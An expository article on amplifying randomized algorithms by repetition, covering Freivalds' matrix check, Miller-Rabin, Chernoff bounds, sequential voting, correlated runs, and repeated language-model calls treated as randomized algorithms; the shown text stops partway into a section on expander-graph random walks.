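# Error reduction by repetition in randomized algorithms, interactive proofs and repeated AI calls

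## Randomized algorithms and what their error probability means

A randomized algorithm uses coin tosses to decide some of its steps. Different runs can therefore give different results on the same input (Karp, 1991), so the algorithm's behavior has to be described in terms of probabilities. Error reduction by repetition, which complexity theorists also call amplification, is the standard way to make the answers reliable. It consists of running the algorithm many times with new coin tosses and returning the answer that most runs gave. If an algorithm errs a third of the time, the majority answer from a few hundred runs is wrong less than once in a million times.

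This result requires two conditions. Each run must use new random bits, independent of the input and of the bits used in all other runs. Whatever the input, a single run must also be more likely to be right than wrong, though a weaker condition is enough for an algorithm that can err in only one of its two answers. The condition on the input is easy to overlook because "right two times out of three" can describe two quite different kinds of algorithm, and repetition reduces the error of only one of them.

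### The success probability of a run

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind, such as whether a number is prime or whether a system of equations has a solution. A deterministic algorithm computes its answer from the input x alone. A randomized algorithm also uses a string r of random bits, so Batubara (2026), in *Randomized Complexity Classes*, writes it as A(x, r). Together, x and r fully determine the answer. The algorithm can generate the random bits as it runs or receive them all at the start; *Modeling randomized computation*, a chapter of an online textbook, proves that the two descriptions are equivalent.

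That gives an exact meaning to "the probability that the algorithm is right". Suppose a run uses m random bits. There are 2^m possible strings r, all equally likely, and the success probability on input x is

q(x) = (number of strings r for which A(x, r) is right) / 2^m.

In this formula, the input x is fixed and only the coin flips are random. In textbooks, "errs with probability at most 1/3" means that q(x) is at least 2/3 for every x, even one chosen by an adversary who knows everything, including the algorithm's code, except how the coins will fall.

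### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Suppose we want to check whether AB = C for three n by n matrices A, B and C. The obvious test is to multiply A by B and compare the result with C, which takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) recounts that Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster test in 1977, when the fastest known multiplication method, Strassen's, took on the order of n^2.81 steps. Freivalds' test picks a column vector r, setting each of its n entries to 0 or 1 by a coin toss. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares A(Br) with Cr. The output is yes if they are equal and no otherwise. This avoids computing AB and requires only three products of a matrix with a vector, each taking n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is three million multiplications instead of the billion required by the schoolbook method.

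For example, suppose A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 3], where semicolons separate the rows. Their product is [4 6; 10 12], but the claimed product is C = [4 6; 10 13], which is wrong in the last entry. The coin flips can produce four possible vectors r.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | yes (wrong) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | yes (wrong) |
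| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | no (right) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | no (right) |

Two of the four vectors detect the error, so q(x) = 1/2 on this input. The value of q(x) depends on the input. With C = [5 6; 10 13], which is wrong in two places, every vector except the zero vector detects the error, so q(x) = 3/4. With the correct C, every vector gives agreement, so q(x) = 1.

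*A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) gives the theorem that a wrong product C passes with probability at most 1/2 when r is a uniformly random 0/1 vector. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr equals d·r_j + s, where s depends only on the other entries of r. Suppose r_j is chosen last. Then s is already fixed, and the two equally likely values of entry i, s and s + d, differ, so at most one of them is zero. The choice of r_j therefore exposes the error with probability at least 1/2, whatever the other entries of r are. This holds for any A, B and C fixed before r is drawn, even if C was chosen to fool the test.

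The bound is 1/2 because r_j can take only two values. If the entries of the matrices and of r come from a finite field F (a finite set of numbers with the usual four operations), at most one of the |F| values of r_j makes the check miss the error, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|F|. *Maverick* (2026), a method for verifying language-model computations delegated to another machine, uses the check with this bound. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, also reduces the randomness needed by drawing a single number r from the integers modulo a prime p and using the vector (1, r, r², ..., r^(n−1)). This version misses an error with probability at most (n − 1)/p. The 0/1 version is the easiest to follow by hand, but its error bound of 1/2 means it needs the most repetitions to reach a given error probability.

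### Five kinds of guarantee

Complexity theory sorts decision problems by the errors that an efficient algorithm for them may make. Here, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. An input is called a yes-input or a no-input according to its correct answer. A problem belongs to a class in the table below if some polynomial-time randomized algorithm meets both conditions in that class's row. The thresholds are from Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011).

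| Class | On every yes-input | On every no-input |
|---|---|---|
| RP (randomized polynomial time) | yes with probability at least 1/2 | always no |
| co-RP (the mirror image of RP) | always yes | no with probability at least 1/2 |
| ZPP (zero-error probabilistic polynomial time) | yes with probability at least 1/2, otherwise "don't know" | no with probability at least 1/2, otherwise "don't know" |
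| BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) | yes with probability at least 2/3 | no with probability at least 2/3 |
| PP (probabilistic polynomial time) | yes with probability above 1/2 | no with probability above 1/2 |

Freivalds' check fits the co-RP row. It never rejects a correct product, so a "no" proves the product is wrong, while a "yes" is only evidence that it is correct. RP and co-RP algorithms have one-sided error, meaning that only one of their two answers can be wrong. BPP allows two-sided error, so neither answer is conclusive. The numbers 1/2 and 2/3 are conventions, since repetition can make the error as small as desired for all these classes except PP.

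Matrix checking is a slightly artificial example of a problem in co-RP, because multiplying out the matrices answers the question in polynomial time without randomness. Polynomial identity testing is a better example, because nobody has found a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for it. The input is a formula in several variables, such as x² − y² − (x + y)(x − y), and the question is whether it cancels to zero. Expanding the brackets can take exponential time. The algorithm in *The Power of Randomness*, a chapter of a survey on removing randomness from algorithms, instead gives each variable a random value from a set of 2d numbers, where d bounds the degree of the formula, and answers yes if the result is zero. A nonzero polynomial of degree d vanishes on at most d/(2d) = 1/2 of these choices. It remains open whether randomness ever makes an infeasible problem feasible, that is, whether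 BPP is larger than P, the class of problems that deterministic algorithms solve in polynomial time.

ZPP contains exactly the problems that are in both RP and co-RP. If a problem has an algorithm of each kind, running both once gives a ZPP algorithm. A "yes" from the RP algorithm is certain, and so is a "no" from the co-RP algorithm. If neither occurs, the combined algorithm answers "don't know", which happens with probability at most 1/2. Conversely, replacing every "don't know" in a ZPP algorithm with "no" gives an RP algorithm, and replacing it with "yes" gives a co-RP algorithm.

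PP is useless as a standard of reliability, although its requirement to do better than guessing looks natural. Batubara shows why with an algorithm that tests whether any assignment makes a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables true. The algorithm answers yes outright with probability 1/2 − 2^(−102). Otherwise it picks one of the 2^100 assignments at random and answers yes only if that assignment works. If the formula has no solution, the algorithm says yes with probability slightly below 1/2. If it has even one, the chance of picking it raises that probability slightly above 1/2. The algorithm is therefore more likely right than wrong on every input, but in practice it is no better than a coin toss. The gap g = q(x) − 1/2 between its success probability and an even chance is about 2 × 10^(−31), too small to detect in any feasible number of runs. BPP avoids this problem by requiring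 the same sizeable gap on every input.

### Independence

Two events are independent when the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. Knowing whether one happened then doesn't help in guessing whether the other did. For example, when two coins are tossed separately, each lands heads with probability 1/2 and both do with probability 1/4. If instead one coin is tossed and the second is laid beside it with the same side up, each still shows heads with probability 1/2, but the probability that both do is also 1/2. The same is true of two runs of Freivalds' check. If the runs use separately drawn vectors, both miss the error in C = [4 6; 10 13] with probability 1/4. If they use the same vector, both miss it with probability 1/2, so the second run doesn't reduce the chance of missing the error.

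The bits must also be independent of the input. If the person who supplies C knows in advance that the vector will be (1, 1), they can choose C = [4 6; 11 11], whose two errors cancel in the sum, and it will pass every time. The theorem still holds for this C, which a random vector exposes half the time, but it doesn't cover a vector that was already known when C was chosen.

### Provers and verifiers

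An interactive proof is a formal model of this contest. An untrusted prover, who may have unlimited computing power, claims that a statement is true. A verifier with limited computing power and private coins sends questions, reads the replies, and accepts or rejects the claim. Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness error is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. Thaler traces the model to two 1985 papers, one by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff and one by Babai. Thaler's definition requires completeness to be at least 2/3 and soundness error to be at most 1/3. Freivalds' check is a very short interactive proof in which the prover sends only C. Its completeness is 1 and its soundness error is 1/2. The verifier needs the coins because without them the prover could work out every question beforehand,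 and the conversation would achieve no more than a single written proof.

### What a call to a language model is

A language model is also a randomized algorithm. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model and the prompt together define a probability distribution over answers, and each call draws one answer from it. The prompt corresponds to x and the random draws to r. If the question has a definite right answer, q(x) is the total probability of all the answers that get it right. Users can switch the randomness off by always taking the most probable token, and then, apart from small irregularities in the hardware,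 every call with the same prompt returns the same text. With the randomness on, separate calls use fresh random bits. But no counterpart of the argument about the last coin guarantees a lower bound on q(x), which may be 0.99 for one prompt and 0.02 for another.

### Right on every input, or right on most inputs

Two procedures answer the same 300 yes-or-no questions. One is randomized and answers each question correctly with probability q(x) = 2/3. The other is deterministic and is right on 200 questions and wrong on 100. Both score about 200, so their scores on one test don't distinguish them. If the test is repeated, the randomized procedure fails on a different set of about 100 questions, with some overlap, while the deterministic one fails on the same 100. An examiner who knew those 100 questions could set a test on which the deterministic procedure scores zero, but the randomized procedure's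 expected score would be at least two-thirds whichever questions were chosen.

Let q(x) be the probability that a procedure answers input x correctly. A test score estimates the average of q(x) over the questions in the test, whereas the definition of BPP sets a minimum for q(x) over all inputs. If q(x) is at least 2/3 on every input, its average is also at least 2/3, but an average of 2/3 does not guarantee that minimum. For example, a procedure with q(x) = 1 on half the questions and q(x) = 1/3 on the other half averages 2/3, yet it is more likely to be wrong than right on each question in the second half. *The Power of Randomness* requires a randomized algorithm to work on a worst-case input with high probability over its own coin tosses, and calls an algorithm that is correct only for randomly chosen inputs a heuristic.

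Freivalds' check becomes a heuristic if r is always (1, 0) instead of being drawn at random. For 2 by 2 matrices, this fixed version catches every product with a single wrong entry in the first column and misses every product with a single wrong entry in the second. If such errors are equally common in all four positions, it catches half of them, the same fraction as the random version catches on average. But the random version catches each of these errors with probability 1/2, wherever it is. Repeating the fixed version never catches an error it missed the first time, such as the one in C = [4 6; 10 13].

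A language model's benchmark accuracy of 67 per cent is an average over questions. The model could have q(x) = 0.67 on every question, always answer about two-thirds of them correctly and always fail on the rest, or have success probabilities that vary in any other way that averages 0.67.

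## Repeating a run: one-sided error, majority vote and the Chernoff bound

The best rule for combining several runs depends on which answers can be wrong. Freivalds' check never rejects a correct matrix product, so the best rule is to reject the product if any of the k runs rejects it. A wrong product is then accepted only if every run misses the error. Each run misses it with probability at most 1/2 and draws its own random vector independently, so all k runs miss it with probability at most 2^(−k). Ten runs bring the error probability below one in a thousand, and twenty bring it below one in a million.

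Taking a majority vote of these runs may not reduce the error at all. On C = [4 6; 10 13], the wrong product from the worked example, one run detects the error with probability exactly 1/2, so the majority of any odd number of runs is still wrong half the time. One-sided error can be reduced even when a single run succeeds less than half the time. If each run exposes a wrong input with probability p, all k runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, which is at most e^(−pk). With p = 0.1, 132 runs are enough to bring the error probability below one in a million.

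### The Miller–Rabin primality test

Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, applied this rule to testing whether a large number n is prime. His test, now called the Miller-Rabin test, uses a condition that Gary Miller had studied a few years earlier. An answer of "composite" is always right, but an answer of "prime" may be wrong.

The test works with remainders after division by n, and it uses two facts about primes. If n is prime, b^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 for every b from 1 to n − 1. And if n is prime, the only remainders whose square is 1 are 1 and n − 1. For an odd n, write n − 1 as 2^s·m with m odd. One round of the test picks b at random, computes b^m and squares the result s times, which leads to b^(n−1). For a prime n, this sequence must end in 1, and the first 1 must either open the sequence or come directly after n − 1. Any other pattern proves that n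 is composite, and b is then a witness to that fact. (Rabin's original condition also involved greatest common divisors. In a note added in 1978, he credits Donald Knuth and others with the observation that the test can do without them.)

For n = 91 = 7 × 13, we have n − 1 = 2 × 45. If 91 were prime, b^45 would leave remainder 1 or 90 when divided by 91. For b = 2, 2^12 = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1 leaves remainder 1, so 2^45 leaves the same remainder as 2^9 = 512, which is 57. This makes 2 a witness that 91 is composite. For b = 10, 10^3 = 1,000 = 11 × 91 − 1, so 10^45 = (10^3)^15 leaves the same remainder as (−1)^15 = −1, which is 90. A run that draws b = 10 would therefore report 91 as prime. Of the 90 possible values of b, 18 give a remainder of 1 or 90, so one round is wrong about 91 with probability 1/5, and k independent rounds are all wrong with probability 5^(−k).

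Rabin proved that at least three-quarters of the numbers from 1 to n − 1 are witnesses whenever n is composite and greater than 4. One round therefore errs with probability at most 1/4 and k rounds with probability at most 4^(−k), so ten rounds give the same bound as twenty rounds of Freivalds' 0/1 check. *Four Primality Testing Algorithms* states the theorem for the values of b that share no factor with n. For n = 91 there are 72 such values, and 18 of them are not witnesses, which is exactly the quarter the theorem allows. Rabin also lists large composites that come close to his limit, such as 2,000,436,751 = 487 × 1531 × 2683, for which only 75.07 per cent of the possible values are witnesses. Most composites are much easier to detect, and in his runs the first or second b was always a witness.

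Rabin stresses that the bound applies to each n separately, not on average over a range of inputs, and that there are no numbers on which the algorithm behaves poorly. But this is true only if b is drawn at random. A fixed list of bases can miss the same composite every time, and Davenport's *Primality Testing Revisited* gives a 29-digit example.

The error bound describes the procedure, which with 50 rounds will on average make no more than one mistake in 2^100 applications, even if all of them are to the same n. Rabin calls it nonsensical to conclude that a number n that has passed 50 rounds is prime with probability at least 1 − 2^(−100), since n either is prime or isn't.

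The reliability of a "prime" answer also depends on which numbers are tested. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is prime and that every composite passes a round with the full probability of 1/4. Among 1,000 inputs, the prime and about 250 composites pass a single round, so nearly every "prime" answer is wrong. After ten rounds, about one "prime" answer in a thousand is wrong, even though the test errs on any given composite less than once in a million runs.

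### Majority vote when either answer can be wrong

When an algorithm has two-sided error, neither answer is conclusive, so the natural rule is to take a majority vote over several runs. Suppose that one run is right on input x with probability q = 2/3. Three runs give a wrong majority if exactly two are wrong, which has probability 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) = 6/27, or if all three are wrong, which has probability 1/27. The total is 7/27, or 0.259, compared with 0.333 for a single run. Tripling the work removes less than a quarter of the error, a smaller reduction than in the one-sided case. The error does eventually fall exponentially as the number of runs grows, and the Chernoff bound shows how fast.

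Let k be the number of runs and g = q − 1/2 the gap, which must be positive. Let X_i be 1 if run i is right and 0 otherwise, and let Y_i = q − X_i. Each Y_i has average zero because X_i has average q. The majority fails when at most k/2 of the runs are right (counting a tie as a failure), which happens exactly when Y_1 + ... + Y_k ≥ kg. Write P for the probability of this event and E for an average over the random bits. Let t be any positive number, to be chosen at the end.

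1. Exponentials preserve order, so P is also the probability that e^(t(Y_1 + ... + Y_k)) is at least e^(tkg).
2. A quantity that is never negative and has average μ reaches a level a with probability at most μ/a (Markov's inequality). Hence P ≤ e^(−tkg) · E[e^(t(Y_1 + ... + Y_k))].
3. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the average in step 2 equals E[e^(tY_1) · e^(tY_2) · ... · e^(tY_k)].
4. **Independence enters here.** The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the expression in step 3 equals E[e^(tY_1)] · E[e^(tY_2)] · ... · E[e^(tY_k)].
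5. Each of these k factors is at most e^(t²/8), for a reason given below. Hence P ≤ e^(−tkg + kt²/8).
6. The exponent is smallest at t = 4g, where it equals −4kg² + 2kg². Hence P ≤ exp(−2kg²).

Step 5 is a case of Hoeffding's lemma. TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* gives the general form, in which a variable X with average zero that always lies between a and b satisfies E[e^(tX)] ≤ e^(t²(b−a)²/8). Here Y_i takes only the two values q and q − 1, so b − a = 1 and the proof is short. Let L(t) be the logarithm of E[e^(tY_i)]. At t = 0, both L and its slope are zero, because Y_i has average zero. The second derivative of L at any t is the variance of a variable that takes the same two values with altered probabilities p and 1 − p. This variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4, so L(t) ≤ t²/8.

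Without independence, step 4 fails and the benefit of repetition is lost. If all k runs used the same random bits, every Y_i would be the same variable Y, and the average in step 3 would be E[e^(tkY)]. The rest of the argument would then give only the bound exp(−2g²), which doesn't depend on k.

The exponential method in steps 1 to 4 is named after Herman Chernoff, and Wassily Hoeffding published this form of the bound in 1963. According to MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, the sum of independent variables X_i, each between a_i and b_i, exceeds its expectation by u or more with probability at most exp(−2u²/D), where D is the sum of the squares (b_i − a_i)². The majority vote is the case u = kg and D = k. Bentkus (2004) reports in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved on these inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted certain missing factors.

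### How many runs a vote needs

For q = 2/3 the gap is 1/6, and the bound becomes exp(−k/18), which falls below one in a million at k = 249. The next table compares the bound with the exact probability of a wrong majority, calculated by adding the binomial probabilities as in the three-run example.

| Runs | Exact error of the majority | Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.946 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.846 |
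| 11 | 0.122 | 0.543 |
| 21 | 0.056 | 0.311 |
| 249 | 0.00000003 | 0.00000098 |

The bound is far too pessimistic for a handful of runs, and even at one in a million it asks for more than necessary, since 193 runs would do. But it is simple, it holds for every k, and it gives a formula for the number of runs. To bring the error down to δ, it is enough to take

k = ln(1/δ) / (2g²).

The number of runs k depends on the target error δ only through its logarithm, so reducing the error from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles k, from 249 to 498. The gap g has a much larger effect. Halving g quadruples k, and at q = 0.51, where g = 0.01, an error of one in a million takes about 69,000 runs.

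A better proof could not remove the factor 1/g². In k runs, the expected number of right answers exceeds k/2 by kg, while the actual number has a standard deviation of about (√k)/2 when q is near 1/2. The vote becomes reliable only once kg is clearly larger than this standard deviation. The two are equal at k = 1/(4g²), which is 2,500 runs for q = 0.51.

If q is below 1/2, the same calculation applies with the two answers exchanged, and the majority converges on the wrong one. This is why the guarantee has to hold on every input. The earlier procedure, with q(x) = 1 on half the questions and q(x) = 1/3 on the other half, scores 2/3 on average with one run. A majority of 249 runs is right on the first half and almost never right on the second, so repetition lowers the score to about 1/2.

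### Why PP resists amplification

The formula for k also shows that making a PP algorithm reliable can take an impractical number of runs. Batubara's test of a logical formula with 100 variables has a gap of about 2 × 10^(−31), so it needs about 2 × 10^62 runs to reduce the error to one in a million. Each additional variable halves the gap and quadruples the number of runs, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables.

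Majority voting still works if the gap shrinks slowly as inputs get longer. With a gap of 1/n on inputs of length n, the number of runs grows like n², which is still polynomial, although it means almost seven million runs for n = 1,000. BPP would therefore contain the same problems if its definition asked for a gap of 1/n, or of 1 over any fixed power of n, instead of 1/6. A cleverer method than voting might conceivably amplify PP, but it would give an efficient randomized algorithm for satisfiability, the problem that Batubara's algorithm addresses, and so for all of NP (the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that are easy to check). Most complexity theorists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

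### A threshold other than one half

Some algorithms are informative even though a single run is usually wrong on some inputs. Suppose that a run answers yes with probability at least 0.3 on every yes-input and at most 0.2 on every no-input. On a yes-input where the probability is exactly 0.3, a run is wrong 70 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over many runs would almost always return no. Comparing the share of yes-answers with 0.25 instead solves this problem. The same derivation applies with 0.05 in place of g, because an error now requires the share to differ from its expected value by at least 0.05. The formula gives 2,764 runs for an error probability of one in a million.

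An ordinary majority vote also works if the algorithm is modified to change each no answer to yes with probability 1/3. A yes probability of 0.3 then becomes 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 0.533, and 0.2 becomes 0.2 + 0.8/3, or about 0.467, so the new algorithm is right more than half the time on every input. However, the change narrows the distance to the threshold from 0.05 to 0.033, which raises the number of runs to about 6,200. Comparing the original fraction of yes answers with 0.25 is better because it needs fewer runs, but both methods require knowing beforehand a threshold that separates yes-inputs from no-inputs.

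The one-sided rule fits the same scheme. If no-inputs never produce a yes, the threshold can be set just above zero, so a single yes is enough to accept.

### Stopping when one answer leads by k votes

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the result is clear early. If the first 30 runs all agree, another 219 are unlikely to change the outcome. A sequential rule continues until one answer leads the other by k votes and then returns that answer, so the number of runs depends on chance.

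The error of the rule follows from pairing up the possible sequences of votes. With k = 2, one sequence that ends in the right answer is right, wrong, right, right, which has probability q³(1 − q). Exchanging right and wrong throughout gives a sequence that ends in the wrong answer and has probability (1 − q)³q. The first is (q/(1 − q))² times as likely as the second. Every sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead has such a partner, and the ratio is always (q/(1 − q))^k, because the winner has exactly k more votes than the loser. So the rule returns the right answer (q/(1 − q))^k times as often as the wrong one, and since it stops eventually with probability 1,

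error = 1 / (1 + (q/(1 − q))^k).

At q = 2/3 the ratio q/(1 − q) is 2, and a lead of 20 gives an error of 1/(1 + 2^20), just under one in a million. Each run increases the right answer's lead by q − (1 − q) = 2g on average. This is 1/3 here, so reaching a lead of 20 takes about 60 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. The table shows how many runs each rule needs for an error of one in a million.

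| Success probability q | Fixed number of runs, from the Chernoff bound | Lead required | Average number of runs with that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 111 | 13 | 26 |
| 0.667 | 249 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 691 | 35 | 175 |
| 0.51 | 69,078 | 346 | 17,300 |

For small gaps the sequential rule needs about a quarter as many runs as the bound prescribes. It still depends on 1/g².

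The rule is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test compares two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data so far, and it stops when the ratio becomes large enough or small enough. Here the hypotheses are that the right answer is yes, so each run answers yes with probability q, and that the right answer is no, so each run answers yes with probability 1 − q. Every yes multiplies the ratio by q/(1 − q) and every no divides it by the same number. The ratio is therefore always q/(1 − q) raised to the power of the current lead of yes answers over no answers, so waiting for an extreme ratio is the same as waiting for either answer to lead by k. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equally small error probabilities needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

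Running the rule doesn't require knowing q, and it uses fewer runs on inputs where q is high. But choosing k requires a lower bound on q. If a lead of 20 is chosen for q = 2/3, an input whose success probability is really 0.51 takes about 380 runs on average, and the answer is still wrong 31 per cent of the time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use this rule to combine language-model calls in a million-step experiment. Their version also covers questions with more than two possible answers, and it stops when one answer has k more votes than any other. They know of no exact formula for this case, so they assume what they take as the worst case, a single wrong answer with all of the remaining probability 1 − q, which gives the error formula above. Wrong answers that split the vote are easier to beat, so the right answer may then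 win even if q is below 1/2, as long as it is more probable than any one wrong answer.

### Numerical estimates and the median

A majority vote only works if different runs can return the same answer. An algorithm that estimates a quantity may return a slightly different number on every run, even when all the numbers are accurate. Suppose that each run lands within some tolerance of the true value with probability at least 2/3. A single outlier can pull the average of several runs far from the true value, but it can't do this to the median, the middle value after sorting.

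Suppose the true value is 100, the tolerance is 5, and seven runs return, in sorted order, 12, 97, 99, 101, 103, 104 and 250. The average is 109.4, which is outside the tolerance, but the median is 101. The median is always within the tolerance when more than half of the runs are. If it were above 105, then it and every number after it in the sorted list would be too high, and those make up more than half of an odd number of runs. The same argument rules out a median below 95. The median can therefore fail only when at least half of the runs fail, so the bound exp(−2kg²) applies unchanged. With a success probability of 2/3, the median of 249 runs is outside the tolerance less than once in a million times. The actual failure rate is often lower, because errors on opposite sides partly cancel.

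### Many right answers

In a search problem, the task is to find any object with a given property, and there may be many. One example is finding a prime with 250 binary digits. Rabin's method starts at a random number of that length and tests successive odd numbers until one passes. About one number in 173 is prime at this size, so the search is short. But there are more than 10^72 such primes, so two runs will practically never return the same one, even if both are correct.

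Here the lack of agreement does no harm, because anyone can test a proposed prime. When answers are easy to check, the one-sided rule applies, which is to repeat the run until an answer passes. Voting matters when there is no efficient check, but it can be less accurate than a single run if there are many right answers. Suppose that a run returns one of 1,000 valid answers, all equally likely, with probability 0.99, and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.01. Each valid answer has probability 0.00099, so the wrong answer is about ten times as likely as any of them. A plurality vote over enough runs will almost certainly choose the wrong answer, even though a single run returns it only 1% of the time.

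Sometimes the answers differ only in form, and a majority vote can still work if they are grouped before counting. Meyerson and colleagues count two outputs as agreeing only if they match exactly, but suggest that a classifier could group outputs with the same meaning. Grouping doesn't help when the answers differ in more than form, as two different primes do.

A more general solution is to design the algorithm to return the same valid answer on most runs. Lu, Oliveira and Santhanam (2021), in *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time*, define a pseudodeterministic algorithm as a randomized algorithm that, on any input, returns one fixed solution with high probability. They credit the idea to Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser, whose motivation came from cryptography and distributed computing. If the fixed solution, often called the canonical answer, appears with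 probability at least 2/3, the derivation above applies with the canonical answer as the right answer, and a majority vote over k runs fails to return it with probability at most exp(−k/18).

The distinction matters for numerical estimates too. Lu and colleagues study how to estimate, to within 1/10, the share of inputs on which a given logical circuit outputs 1. Trying random inputs and counting how many give 1 solves this easily, and taking the median of several such estimates makes the result as reliable as desired. But running the whole procedure again will usually give a different number. Rounding to a coarse grid helps only if the true share isn't close to a point where the rounded value changes.

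One search for primes in Rabin's experiments does return a canonical answer. He and Vaughan Pratt searched downwards from a power of two instead of from a random number, and the test identified 2^300 − 153 and 2^400 − 593 as the largest primes below 2^300 and 2^400. Anyone who repeats the search with new random bits will get the same two numbers, unless the test makes an error. There is no proof that such a search always ends quickly, because long stretches without primes might exist. Gat and Goldwasser asked whether any pseudodeterministic algorithm generates primes of a given length in polynomial time, and the question was still open when Lu and colleagues wrote. The fastest deterministic method they cite needs on the order of 2^(n/2) steps for a prime of n binary digits. Their own polynomial-time algorithm returns a fixed prime with high probability, but it works only for an infinite sequence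 of primes, not at every length, and it needs a short description of each prime as a hint.

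## What independence contributes and how much of it can be given up

If all 249 runs use the same random bits, they all return the same answer, and at q = 2/3 their vote is wrong a third of the time. If each run uses independent random bits, the vote is wrong less than one time in a million. Between these extremes, some kinds of dependence make the vote unreliable, while others have little effect.

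### Occasional shared coins

Suppose that a program normally draws new bits for each run, but with probability 1 per cent a fault gives all k runs the same bits. This could happen if the runs start in parallel and each one seeds its random number generator from the clock. Let e_k be the error of a majority vote among k independent runs. The program's error is then

0.01 × 1/3 + 0.99 × e_k.

Only the second term depends on k. The total is 5.9 per cent with 21 runs and 0.36 per cent with 101, but it never falls below 0.33 per cent, however many runs the program makes. For the error to be as low as one in a million, the fault would have to occur less than three times in a million.

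### The effective number of samples

A standard measure of dependence is the correlation between two runs. As before, let X_i be 1 if run i is right and 0 otherwise. Each X_i has variance v = q(1 − q). The correlation r of two runs is their covariance divided by v, so it is 0 for independent runs and 1 for runs that share their bits. In the faulty program, two runs are both right with probability q² when their bits are separate and q when their bits are the same, which happens with probability 0.01. Their covariance is therefore 0.01 × (q − q²), and r = 0.01.

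The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are k variances and k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so if every pair has correlation r,

Var(X_1 + ... + X_k) = kv + k(k − 1)rv.

Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)r). An average of m independent runs has variance v/m. The two are equal when

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This m is the effective number of samples. As k grows it approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

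| Correlation r | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | Ceiling 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The formula applies to any correlated votes, including those of different AI models that tend to make the same mistakes. If some pairs are more correlated than others, r is the average over all pairs.

The effective number measures the precision of the average, not the reliability of the vote. The faulty program's effective number never exceeds 100, but its vote is wrong 0.33 per cent of the time, about twelve times as often as a vote among 101 truly independent runs (0.027 per cent). The program's average is nearly always very precise but occasionally completely off, and an average that is always slightly imprecise can have the same variance.

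### Pairwise independence

The same problem appears even when the correlation is zero. Runs are pairwise independent if any two of them are independent, although three or more together may not be. All the covariances are then zero, so the average has the same variance as for fully independent runs. Chebyshev's inequality turns this variance into an error bound. It applies Markov's inequality to the squared deviation, so the average strays from q by g or more with probability at most

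q(1 − q) / (kg²).

At q = 2/3 this is (2/9) / (k/36) = 8/k. An error of one in a million therefore takes 8 million runs instead of 249.

In exchange, pairwise independence needs very few random bits. If each run uses a string of m bits, the strings can be treated as elements of a finite field with 2^m elements. The procedure draws two elements a and b at random and gives run i the string a + ib, where i is a different field element for each run. For any two runs i and j and any two strings u and v, exactly one choice of a and b gives u to run i and v to run j, namely b = (u − v)/(i − j) and a = u − ib. All pairs of strings are therefore equally likely, so the two runs are independent. But any two runs' strings determine a and b, and therefore all the other strings. The procedure uses 2m random bits for up to 2^m runs, whereas 249 independent runs use 249m.

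Chebyshev's inequality is almost exact for some pairwise independent runs. In one example with ten runs, exactly five are right with probability 4/9 and exactly eight are right with probability 5/9, with the right ones chosen at random in either case. A given run is right with probability (4/9)(5/10) + (5/9)(8/10) = 2/3. Two given runs are both right with probability (4/9)(20/90) + (5/9)(56/90) = 4/9, which is (2/3)², so the runs are pairwise independent. Yet the vote is tied 44 per cent of the time, so it fails more often than a single run. Ten fully independent runs fail to give a right majority only 21 per cent of the time. Similar examples exist for every k that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6, and they fail with probability 8/(k + 8), so pairwise independence is not enough to guarantee the exponential bound.

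### Random walks on expander graphs

Dependent runs can still give an exponentially small error. One method treats all 2^m strings as the vertices of a graph in which every vertex has d neighbours. A random walk starts at a random vertex, which takes m random bits, and then moves repeatedly to a random neighbour, which takes only log₂ d bits per step. The algorithm runs once on the string at each vertex the walk visits. Every vertex is equally likely at each step, so each run is still right with probability q. But successive strings are heavily dependent, because each one leaves only d possibilities for the next.

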